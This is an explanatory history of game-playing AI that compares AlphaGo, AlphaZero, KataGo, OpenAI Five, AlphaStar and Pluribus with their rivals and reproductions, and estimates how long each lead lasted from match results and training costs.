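In December 2014, two groups published the same approach, training a deep network to predict expert moves. At the University of Edinburgh, Clark and Storkey trained an eight-layer network that predicted 44.4% of moves in one collection of games and 41.1% in another. Without any search, it consistently beat GNU Go, an older program. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that their twelve-layer network predicted 55.2% of moves and won 97% of its games against GNU Go. They say in a footnote that the two groups arrived at the approach independently, and that they learned of the Edinburgh work only after finishing their own.

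The second paper was an early report from the group that went on to build AlphaGo. Three of its four authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Brain, and all four later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. Maddison and colleagues had already connected their network to a tree search, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. Clark and Storkey's work at Edinburgh shows that outsiders also had the first component, the network, but they had much less computing power. They wrote that running time was their main limit and that bigger networks almost always did better.

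Value networks were older still. Maddison and colleagues cite a small convolutional network from 1994 that learned from self-play to predict which side would end up with each part of the board. Later networks of this kind remained weak, and many researchers had concluded that no network could learn to evaluate Go positions. DeepMind made the idea work by using a far larger network and a training set that the network couldn't memorise.

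Facebook's Darkforest was AlphaGo's closest independent rival. Its main developers, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu, began work in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), and put a first version on the KGS Go server on 31 August, five weeks before the Fan Hui match. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a twelve-layer network that learned to predict the next three moves instead of one. It correctly predicted the next move 57.1% of the time, slightly better than AlphaGo's match network on similar data, and reached amateur 3 dan without search.

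Darkforest reached 5 dan with tree search and 44 GPUs. A version with 64 GPUs came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016, behind Zen and another program, DolBaram. It lost a winning position against Zen because of a bug in its time management, and the developers say it would otherwise have come first. Given four handicap stones, Darkforest won one game and lost one against a 6-dan professional from Korea. AlphaGo had already beaten a lower-ranked professional without a handicap.

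Darkforest had no value network. DeepMind measured how much that mattered by removing parts of AlphaGo and rating what was left:

| Parts in use, on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
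| Rollouts alone | 1,457 |

Darkforest has the design in the second row. Without the value network, AlphaGo was still 487 points ahead of Crazy Stone, which was rated 1,929. Adding the network gained another 474 points. Tian and Zhu considered Darkforest only about equal to Crazy Stone, although Darkforest had over five times as many GPUs as AlphaGo's single machine. The comparison is rough because the programs ran under different conditions. If it is close to right, about half of AlphaGo's single-machine advantage over Darkforest came from better versions of the parts both programs used.

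The two papers suggest some reasons for that difference. Darkforest used its network to pick a shortlist of three to five moves and then ignored the probabilities, whereas AlphaGo used them in the bonus throughout the search. Tian and Zhu admit that the shortlist sometimes missed the one move that would save a group of stones. After AlphaGo's publication, they also tried to build a fast move predictor like the one DeepMind had described. Theirs was slightly more accurate than DeepMind's, at 25.1%, but in their program it worked less well than Pachi's handwritten rules.

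Computing power mattered less than it might seem. One pass through AlphaGo's three training stages took 50 GPUs about 29 days, or 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the time to generate the value network's games. Tian and Zhu got good results training Facebook's Darkforest on four GPUs for about two weeks, or 56 GPU-days. But Facebook had 64 GPUs available for a tournament, so it could have used more for training. It committed far fewer people to the project, with two authors on the Darkforest paper compared with 20 on AlphaGo's.

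Facebook might eventually have reached AlphaGo's level. In their closing section, Tian and Zhu propose training a second network to evaluate positions, and correcting the first network whenever the search prefers a different move. But the surviving text is a revision that already cites AlphaGo, so it isn't proof that they had these ideas independently.

### The rivals of 2016 and 2017

Zen, a commercial program by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, shows how far rivals trailed AlphaGo at the time of the Seoul match. On 23 March 2016, eight days after the match ended, Zen beat the professional Kobayashi Koichi with three handicap stones. Ojima then rebuilt it around deep learning as DeepZenGo. In November 2016, it won one of three games without a handicap against Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional. It was the second program, after AlphaGo, to win such a game against a top player.

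DeepZenGo had similar results the following March. In a tournament against three leading professionals, it lost to Mi Yuting and Park Junghwan and beat Iyama Yuta. It later beat Ichiriki Ryo, a 7-dan professional, in an exhibition game. That brought its total to three wins in seven games without a handicap.

The Chinese internet company Tencent reportedly started work on its program, Fine Art, in early 2016 and had it playing at professional strength by the end of the year. In March 2017 Fine Art won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Japan, against a field of about 30 programs, with DeepZenGo second. Darkforest had come second in the same tournament a year earlier, behind DeepZenGo's predecessor, Zen. Fine Art also beat Ichiriki without a handicap, and had already beaten Ke Jie several times online.

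Both companies began or redirected their work after seeing AlphaGo succeed, so DeepZenGo and Fine Art are evidence of how long it took to turn a published method into a working system, rather than of independent discovery. Each program seems to have taken somewhat less than a year to reach professional strength.

### Dating the first match

AlphaGo never played DeepZenGo or Fine Art, so any date for when they reached its level has to come from the programs' results against people. AlphaGo's level is also uncertain. A player exactly as strong as Lee Sedol would win at least four games out of five against him about 19% of the time, so AlphaGo's 4–1 win doesn't prove that it was far stronger than he was.

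DeepZenGo's strength is similarly uncertain. If the Lee Sedol version had an 80% chance of winning each game against top professionals, an equally strong program would win three or fewer out of seven only about 3% of the time. If the chance was 60%, that would happen 29% of the time. DeepZenGo was probably weaker than the Lee Sedol version, but its results are also consistent with equal strength. Its win against Cho is more comparable to the record of the Fan Hui version, which had only beaten a 2-dan professional.

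Fine Art has a good claim to be the first program to reach the level of the AlphaGo version that played Lee Sedol. By March 2017, it had finished ahead of DeepZenGo in a tournament and beaten the world's top-ranked player more than once. This evidence has weaknesses, since online games are often fast, a count of wins means little without the losses, and one exhibition game against Ichiriki adds only a little. Fine Art may have reached that level by the end of 2016, when it was reportedly as strong as a professional. A more cautious date is 10 December 2017, when it beat DeepZenGo in the final of another tournament.

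None of these results comes close to Master's 60 straight wins. Fine Art could have been at Master's level by December 2017, but beating DeepZenGo doesn't show it, since DeepZenGo had been losing to professionals that spring. 2018 seems more likely. DeepMind didn't publish the method until October 2017, in the paper on AlphaGo Zero, Master's successor, which was trained without human games.

| Version | Announcement or public games | First plausible match | Lead |
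|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui version | 27 January 2016 | DeepZenGo, November 2016 | About 10 months |
| Lee Sedol version | March 2016 | Fine Art, March 2017 | About 12 months (range 9 to 21) |
| Master | January 2017 | After December 2017, probably 2018 | More than 11 months |

The Fan Hui version also had a hidden lead of 110 days, from the last game on 9 October 2015 to the announcement on 27 January 2016. DeepMind submitted its paper to *Nature* after 33 days. Review took another 55 days and publication 22 more, so most of the delay came from the journal's process. DeepZenGo's first win came about 13 months after the Fan Hui match, and Fine Art's success at the UEC Cup came about 17 months after it. The lengths of the hidden leads for the Lee Sedol version and Master are unknown because DeepMind has not said when it finished those versions.

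Open-source programs took longer to reach AlphaGo's level. Facebook released Darkforest's code in 2016, but it played only at amateur 5 dan level. Leela, a free program by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, began using deep learning in February 2017 and finished eighth in an international tournament for Go programs that August. The open-source programs that reached AlphaGo's level came from attempts to reproduce AlphaGo Zero.

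Rivals were also further behind DeepMind than these leads suggest. Master had started beating professionals more than two months before Fine Art won the UEC Cup. Tencent had caught up with the AlphaGo of a year earlier, but DeepMind's newest version was about three stones stronger than that.

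## Repeating AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero from their published papers

On 18 October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the successor to the Go program that had beaten Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. Earlier versions had started from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0 after three days of training. After 40 days it was stronger than the Master version.

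DeepMind described the method in *Nature* but did not release the code or weights, so rivals who wanted an equal program had to rebuild it from the description. Several groups soon tried, and their experience is a good test of how much a lead depends on keeping the method secret.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero uses one network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. The network's input is 17 board-sized grids of zeros and ones, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Sixteen show each side's stones in the current position and the seven before it, and the last shows whose turn it is. The network outputs a probability for every move and a number for the expected result. The tree search works much as it did in AlphaGo but without rollouts, so the network alone evaluates each new position.

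Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, a paper on Facebook's attempt to rebuild the program, break the training down into steps that run continuously:

1. The current network plays games against itself. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move and records what share of them went through each candidate move.
2. At the end of a game, the program labels every position in it with the result.
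3. A training computer draws random positions from the latest 500,000 games. It adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the recorded shares and its predicted result comes closer to the real one.
4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the current one and replaces it if it wins at least 55%.

The loop works because the search improves on the network's first guess. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but simulations that try the move keep reaching good positions. The search might then spend half its simulations on that move. Training raises the network's probability towards 50%, so the next search starts from a better guess. The game results provide an independent check on the network's predictions, because the rules of Go determine who won.

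Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write as

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where

- *z* is the result of the game for the player to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss;
- *v* is the result the network predicted;
- **π** is the list of search shares, one for each move, and **π**ᵀ log **p** means multiplying each share by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move and adding up the products;
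- **p** is the network's list of move probabilities;
- θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares;
- *c* is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, which discourages large weights and so makes it harder for the network to memorise its training games.

If the network predicts 0.2 for a player who goes on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the search spent 80% of its simulations on one move and 20% on another, and the network had given those moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, the second term is 0.59. It would be at its minimum, 0.50, if the network had also given them 80% and 20%.

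At least one other group had thought of this loop. In May 2017, five months before DeepMind's announcement, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London posted a paper describing a very similar method for playing Hex, a simpler board game. Silver and colleagues cite it as an earlier success. But nobody outside DeepMind had made the loop work for full-sized Go.

### AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish

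DeepMind introduced AlphaZero on 5 December 2017, seven weeks after AlphaGo Zero. It applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Because chess and shogi have draws, AlphaZero predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning. It also omits a step in which AlphaGo Zero rotated and mirrored each Go position to get eight training examples from one. That step doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

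AlphaZero removed the 400-game test, which was the change that mattered most to people rebuilding the system. It continuously updates one network and always uses the latest version for self-play. It also runs 800 simulations per move in training instead of 1,600. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
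|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for chess programs. It searched 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000, so AlphaZero must have been far better at selecting which positions to examine.

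Chess programmers, including Stockfish's co-author Tord Romstad, objected to the conditions of the match. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for hard ones, a skill its developers had spent years improving. The version used was a year old, and its table of positions already examined had only 1 gigabyte of memory. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, or about 4.2 billion a minute, so the table had about a quarter of a byte for each. The hardware was also hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors. Another complaint was that Stockfish had no library of prepared opening moves. DeepMind had partly dealt with this by also playing 100 games from each of 12 popular openings, and AlphaZero won all 12 of those matches.

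DeepMind answered most of the other objections in a fuller paper in *Science* in December 2018. In a 1,000-game match, again against Stockfish 8, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes for its hash table. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018. AlphaZero was therefore stronger than Stockfish, but not by much. Its score of 57% in the 1,000 games corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, and its 64% in the 2017 match to about 100. For comparison, Master was more than 1,100 points above the AlphaGo version that played Lee Sedol.

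### Leela Zero and its volunteers

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written the Go program Leela, released the code of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017. He had turned DeepMind's description into a working program in one week, but he had no weights for it.

DeepMind generated 29 million games for its strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, or 5.8 billion moves at about 200 moves a game. *Zero performance*, a post on a mailing list for Go programmers, estimated that repeating this work would take about 1,700 years on the author's hardware, at nine seconds per move. The post proposed sharing the work among volunteers but expected only about ten to join, or 80 with a lot of luck.

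More than 500 computers were generally connected to the project. If each had been as fast as the one in the estimate, 500 would have needed 3.4 years. Leela Zero ran for about that long, until February 2021, but it didn't follow DeepMind's run exactly. Its first network, in November 2017, had a single layer. As progress slowed, the project moved to larger networks, with up to 40 blocks (small groups of layers). Small networks need little computation, so the early games took much less of it than DeepMind's.

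By April 2018 Leela Zero was the strongest open-source Go program, and on 28 April it finished third in an international tournament in Fuzhou, China. Tencent's PhoenixGo, also built on DeepMind's published method, beat Fine Art, another Tencent program, 2–1 in the final.

### ELF OpenGo and its professional opponents

Facebook returned to Go around the start of 2018 with ELF OpenGo. Yuandong Tian, who had led work on Darkforest, was again one of the main developers. The new program reused Darkforest's code for the rules of the game. Facebook supplied 2,000 V100 GPUs, Nvidia's fastest at the time, for self-play.

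In April 2018 an early version of ELF OpenGo played five games against each of four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, including those ranked third and fifth. It won all 20 games. The program had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, while the humans had unlimited time and would be paid more if they won. ELF OpenGo also beat Leela Zero 980–18 with equal time per move. Facebook released the code and weights on 2 May.

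This is the most convincing date for when an open program first matched the AlphaGo version that played Lee Sedol. It came nearly 26 months after the games in Seoul, about twice as long as Fine Art seems to have taken. Leela Zero may have reached that level slightly earlier, but nobody had tested it as thoroughly against top players.

It is harder to tell how close ELF OpenGo came to AlphaGo Zero. A program that wins 20 games in a row probably has at least an 86% chance of winning each one, but a program that wins 60 in a row, as Master did, probably has at least a 95% chance. Tian and colleagues only call their program "arguably comparable" to the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained for three days. If the two were comparable, that version's lead was about six months. DeepMind also trained a 40-block version for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against Master. DeepMind never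 let outsiders play that version, so nobody can say when a rival caught up.

Facebook's team also couldn't reproduce its own April version, because the developers had changed the code while it was training. They retrained the program from scratch and released the result, with the training games, in February 2019, according to Facebook AI Research (2019) and the accompanying paper. The second run lasted 16 days and produced a program about 150 Elo points stronger.

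### What the papers left out

Tian and colleagues at Facebook list the settings that DeepMind's papers had left unclear. One was the constant in the search bonus, which DeepMind had given as 5 for the 2016 program but left out for its successors. If the constant is too low, the search misses good moves, and if it is too high, the simulations are spread too thinly to look far ahead. The Facebook team tried several values and settled on 1.5.

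Another missing setting was the virtual loss. When many simulations run at once, they tend to explore the same promising move. The program spreads them out by temporarily counting a loss against each position a simulation is passing through. The size of this loss greatly affects how well the program plays. Against a program set to 1, one set to 0.1 won 22% of its games, and one set to 5 won 30%.

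Other problems came from running the system, and no list of settings would have prevented them:

- Early in training, the network thought White was winning more often than it was. Black therefore resigned too soon, the games became too similar, and the network risked learning its own mistake. The team fixed this by drawing equally on games that Black and White had won.
- The network rescales its internal signals using running averages, and these went out of date as the weights changed. The team had to recalculate them after every 1,000 adjustments.
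- When a new network played the current one, it was tempting to start 1,000 games and use the first 400 to finish. That favours short games and gives a misleading score.
- Training suffered when there were too few new games for each adjustment, so adding more training computers would have made the program worse.

Facebook's largest gain came from DeepMind's second paper, on AlphaZero. The team first built the AlphaGo Zero version, in which self-play stops whenever a new network takes over. Switching to AlphaZero's continuous updates made self-play more than five times as fast on their hardware. The team also trained small networks for 12 hours with each method, and the AlphaZero version won 100–0. Facebook might have needed considerably longer if DeepMind had published only the first paper.

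Bugs slowed Leela Zero's learning for the first 10–15% of its run, according to Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Leela Zero also learned partly from games played by ELF OpenGo's released networks, so its later strength came partly from Facebook's computing power and not only from rebuilding DeepMind's system.

### What each program cost to train

David Wu released KataGo in February 2019, sixteen months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. His employer, the trading firm Jane Street, supplied the GPUs. He describes a 19-day run on about 27 V100 GPUs in the November 2020 revision of his paper. The resulting program beat ELF OpenGo's final version in 239 of 400 games when both ran 1,600 simulations per move, and did slightly better when both had equal time.

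A chip-year is one chip running for a year. Counting only the chips that generated games for AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, the three Go runs compare as follows:

| Run | Chips | Time | Chip-years | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017 paper) | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 | 21 million |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 | about 20 million |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 | 4.2 million |

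The time for ELF OpenGo ends at the checkpoint the team used as its final network, but the number of games covers all 16 days. Wu gives a higher figure for AlphaZero, 41 TPU-years, based on the 2018 paper. His figure implies about three days of training.

TPUs and GPUs are hard to compare. Tian and colleagues estimate that one of their GPUs generated moves about half as fast as a TPU did for AlphaGo Zero, but they also cite an image-recognition test in which one TPU was as fast as eight GPUs. With those ratios, AlphaZero's Go run took from about 40 to 330 GPU-years, so Facebook may have used more computation than DeepMind or much less.

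ELF OpenGo and KataGo were trained on the same type of GPU, so their compute can be compared directly. Wu based his claim of a fiftyfold reduction on dividing ELF OpenGo's 74 GPU-years by KataGo's 1.4, which gives 53. He reached about the same figure by estimating how many times each program evaluated a position during self-play and adjusting for network size. By that measure, KataGo was about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, although the estimate for Leela Zero is very rough and leaves out the compute used to generate the games it took from ELF OpenGo.

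Wu tested where the saving came from by leaving out one technique at a time in two-day training runs and measuring how much longer the program needed to reach the same strength.

| Technique | How it helps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Shows the network which part of the board it misjudged | 1.65 |
| Summaries of the whole board inside the network | Lets distant stones affect a local decision | 1.60 |
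| Go-specific inputs, such as stones that are about to be captured | Saves the network from discovering them itself | 1.55 |
| Mixing deep and quick searches | Produces more finished games for the same computing power | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Gives the network more to learn from each position | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to test unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training target | Finds surprising moves without teaching poor ones | 1.25 |

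KataGo mixes deep and quick searches to address a conflict in DeepMind's method. Each game gives the network only one result to learn from, so it learns to predict winners best from many quickly played games, but it learns to choose moves best from deep searches. KataGo searches deeply on only a quarter of its turns and trains on those alone, playing the rest quickly to finish the game.

The six speed-ups multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five to explain. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the gains, since several techniques helped more as training went on. He attributes some of the rest to differences in software and hardware. He didn't have the resources to repeat Facebook's run to check.

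Several of these techniques were already public. Darkforest had learned to predict future moves in 2015, other Go programs had used similar inputs, and image recognition researchers had published a technique similar to the whole-board summaries. DeepMind had left out knowledge of Go to show that its method didn't need it. A rival who only wanted a strong Go program could use that knowledge and match DeepMind for much less money. But it took time to find out which additions helped, and Wu could do so partly because earlier projects had released their code and networks for him to test against.

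Although KataGo's training was efficient, its later networks used more computing power. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts their training at more than 15,000 GPU-days and calls KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program of the time.

### Two ways to catch up in chess

Leela Chess Zero began on 9 January 2018, five weeks after the AlphaZero paper. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Gary Linscott, one of Stockfish's authors, started it by adapting Leela Zero to chess. Volunteers again supplied the computing power, and they could follow the project's instructions for running the program on free Google credits.

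Leela Chess Zero finished last in the lowest division of TCEC in April 2018, with 1 win, 2 draws and 25 losses. Its only win came when its opponent crashed. After DeepMind published a fuller paper in December 2018, the developers added details that the first paper had omitted, and the program's playing strength and training speed improved. It lost the next TCEC final to Stockfish 50½–49½, then won the following one 53½–46½ in May 2019.

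That win corresponds to a lead of about 24 Elo points over the 2019 version of Stockfish, while AlphaZero had led Stockfish 8, from 2016, by about 50. Stockfish was improving quickly and had probably gained at least 30 points in between, which would make Leela Chess Zero at least as strong as AlphaZero, though the matches used different hardware and openings. If so, AlphaZero's lead in chess lasted at most about 17 months. The first match was also an open one.

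Stockfish's developers caught up in a different way. Silver and colleagues note that earlier chess programs had combined neural networks with alpha-beta search, but had never competed with programs that used faster, handwritten evaluation functions. In 2018 Yu Nasu, a Japanese shogi programmer, designed a small network that avoided most of the delay of evaluating positions with a neural network. Each of its many inputs represents a particular piece on a particular square, in relation to the king. A move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update the first layer with a few additions and subtractions instead of recalculating it. The remaining layers are small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor.

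Stockfish adopted this type of network, called NNUE, in August 2020. Its developers trained the first version on positions that Stockfish itself had scored by searching ahead, and they later used data from Leela Chess Zero as well. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, so it gained much of a neural network's accuracy in evaluating positions without giving up most of its speed. It beat Leela Chess Zero 54½–45½ in the next TCEC final and has won every later final between the two.

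Go programmers had no such alternative. Before AlphaGo, their best programs needed handicap stones against professionals, and every program known to have caught up did so with deep networks and tree search like DeepMind's. In chess, AlphaZero was only slightly ahead of Stockfish, a free program that hundreds of people were already improving. Stockfish's developers needed only one part of the new approach, a learned evaluation function, and could do without the expensive rest.

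## Game-playing systems that few rivals tried to match

DeepMind had rivals from the start with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, because Go and chess programmers were already competing with one another. Five later game-playing systems faced much less competition. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. In 2022 Cicero played competitively against people at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, and DeepNash ranked in the top three on a website for the board game Stratego. DeepNash's lead has the clearest end, about three years later, while the other four leads are censored.

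### Telling a hard problem from an abandoned one

Suppose a capable group makes a serious attempt to match a result with probability *a* each year, and an attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The chance that the result is still unmatched after *n* years is (1 − *as*)ⁿ. After five years, that chance is 62% whether attempts are rare but usually succeed (*a* = 0.1, *s* = 0.9) or common but usually fail (*a* = 0.9, *s* = 0.1). The length of a lead is therefore not enough to tell whether the result was hard to match or few groups tried.

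Other evidence can show whether rivals were likely to have tried:

- **Published attempts.** A paper on a rival system proves that somebody tried. A lack of papers proves much less.
- **Rewards for a second winner.** Rivals have more reason to try if the first system left money or prestige unclaimed.
- **Access to the game.** A rival must be able to run a huge number of practice games, and then find strong opponents for the finished program.
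- **Restrictions in the original contest.** If the first system won a simplified game, a rival can copy the simplification for little credit or attempt something harder.

### OpenAI Five and a game that kept changing

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five acted about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game.

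*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of about 159 million weights, with one copy controlling each hero. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to rewards. It received rewards for winning and for useful steps along the way, such as collecting resources. It played 80% of its practice games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

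On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Excluding those, it won 99.0%. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams.

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let one player control several units at once. A rival could therefore still have been the first to win at the full game.

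However, a rival would also have had to keep up with regular rule changes by Valve, the game's maker. A program has to play the current version to face human teams, and OpenAI moved to a new one eight days before the match. Retraining from scratch after every change would have cost too much. Instead, OpenAI's engineers used a method they called surgery, which adds inputs to a network or enlarges its layers while preserving the network's skill. They did this more than twenty times. Training stopped nine days after the match, so testing a later program directly against OpenAI's would require old copies of both OpenAI's program and the game.

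Practice games were also slow. OpenAI had to run Valve's own software, at about half normal speed, on a large number of machines. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) shows how much less computing power training can take when researchers can rewrite the game. Generals.io is a much simpler strategy game in which players also see only part of the map. The paper's version of it runs at more than 40 million frames a second on one GPU. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the resulting program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Dota 2's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so rewriting it in the same way would be a large project. These difficulties gave even a well-funded laboratory good reasons to choose another game.

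### AlphaStar and its successors in StarCraft II

StarCraft II players build an economy and an army, and may control hundreds of units. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league of programs. Main agents played themselves and every other program in the league. Main exploiters played only the main agents, to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation stage so they would find new strategies.

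The league was meant to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. A program may learn strategy B to beat A, then C to beat B, and then return to A because it beats C. The league keeps old opponents, so a main agent has to remain able to beat them.

*AI and Wargaming* (2020) quotes DeepMind as saying that the league ran for 14 days, with 16 TPUs per agent, and that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. It reached Grandmaster, the highest level, with all three of the game's races, which have different units and need different strategies.

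Researchers had better access to StarCraft II than to most commercial games because DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, had introduced a research platform for it in 2017. Other groups did use AlphaStar's approach. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent published *TStarBot-X*, an open-source study of how to make league training for the full game more efficient. Three researchers did most of the design and engineering. Another group worked on making league training more robust and more responsive to the opponent in the ROA-Star paper, cited in *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025).

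These projects show that others did try to match AlphaStar, but it is harder to say when one of them equalled it. AlphaStar earned its rank against a broad range of human players, which is a different test from winning a few games against professionals or beating a rebuilt copy of AlphaStar. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone in StarCraft II, though reviews tend to credit whichever system came first.

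AlphaStar's rank may also overstate how hard it was to beat. Brown and Sandholm (2019) reported in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that, by July 2019, people had learned to beat both the Dota 2 program and an early version of AlphaStar as they gained experience against them. In sample games shown in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023), AlphaStar kept building units that were ineffective against the enemy's army. For example, it kept defending with Queens, a ground unit, against a force of mostly Liberator aircraft. These games were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often this happened.

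*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later paper on training from recorded games, measures robustness by an agent's worst result against any of a set of reference opponents. A rival could match AlphaStar's ladder rank and still be much easier or much harder to exploit.

### Pluribus and the $144 strategy

Pluribus, built by Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Earlier programs had beaten professionals only in two-player poker, where the theoretical target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. That guarantee doesn't hold with more players, so Brown and Sandholm aimed instead for a program that consistently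 beat strong humans.

Pluribus first computed a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself. It used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which works like this:

1. The program plays a hand, starting with random choices.
2. It goes back over one player's decisions and works out what each alternative would have earned. If folding lost $100 and calling would have won $200, the regret for not calling is $300.
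3. It adds these regrets to running totals, and in later hands it chooses actions with higher totals more often.

To limit computation, Pluribus considers only 1 to 14 bet sizes at a time and treats similar hands as identical. During play, it works out a more detailed strategy for the current situation. Ordinary look-ahead fails when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program might assume that its opponent will choose evenly among the three options. Always playing rock then looks as good as any other strategy, but a real opponent would switch to paper. Pluribus therefore assumes that each player can choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint strategy, or versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising.

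Computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors. Sandholm told Scientific American (*Humans Fold*) that it needed "no extreme hardware".

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals over 12 days. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet, $100 in these games) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Two professionals also each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both averages were calculated with a statistical method that removes some of the effect of luck.

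Computing cost can't have kept rivals from matching this result. The basic method wasn't secret either, since every competitive Texas hold'em program of the previous six years had used some form of counterfactual regret minimisation. At least one other group had the necessary skill. It published DeepStack, a two-player program, in *Science* in 2017, the same year that Brown and Sandholm's earlier program, Libratus, beat leading professionals.

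Brown and Sandholm withheld the code for Pluribus because, they said, people play poker commercially and the risks of releasing it outweighed the benefits. But they published pseudocode, a step-by-step description, for the main components. Gian-Carlo Pascutto had needed only a week to turn DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero into a program, so the missing code probably delayed a competent poker team by months at most. Two companies in which Brown and Sandholm both owned shares also had an exclusive licence to earlier code that made up most of Pluribus. The licence kept others from using that code, but didn't by itself stop them from writing a new program based on the published ideas.

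Withholding the code made it harder to prove that another program was as good. A rival that can't play against Pluribus has to repeat the experiment with human professionals. Brown and Sandholm paid theirs $50,000 for the main test, almost 350 times the cost of computing the blueprint. The result would also be imprecise. If a rival played the same number of hands with the same standard error, the difference between the two win rates would have a margin of error of about 69 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That is more than Pluribus's own win rate, so a program that only broke even against the professionals would be statistically indistinguishable from it.

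Anyone with a program as good as Pluribus could also make more money by using it privately than by publishing it. Facebook AI calculated that Pluribus would earn about $1,000 an hour against five humans if each chip were worth a dollar. At that rate, it would recover the $144 in under ten minutes. Online poker rooms generally ban such programs, which gives users another reason to hide them. Nobody knows how many private users there are, because they would leave no public trace, so an equally good program may have existed privately long before any public one.

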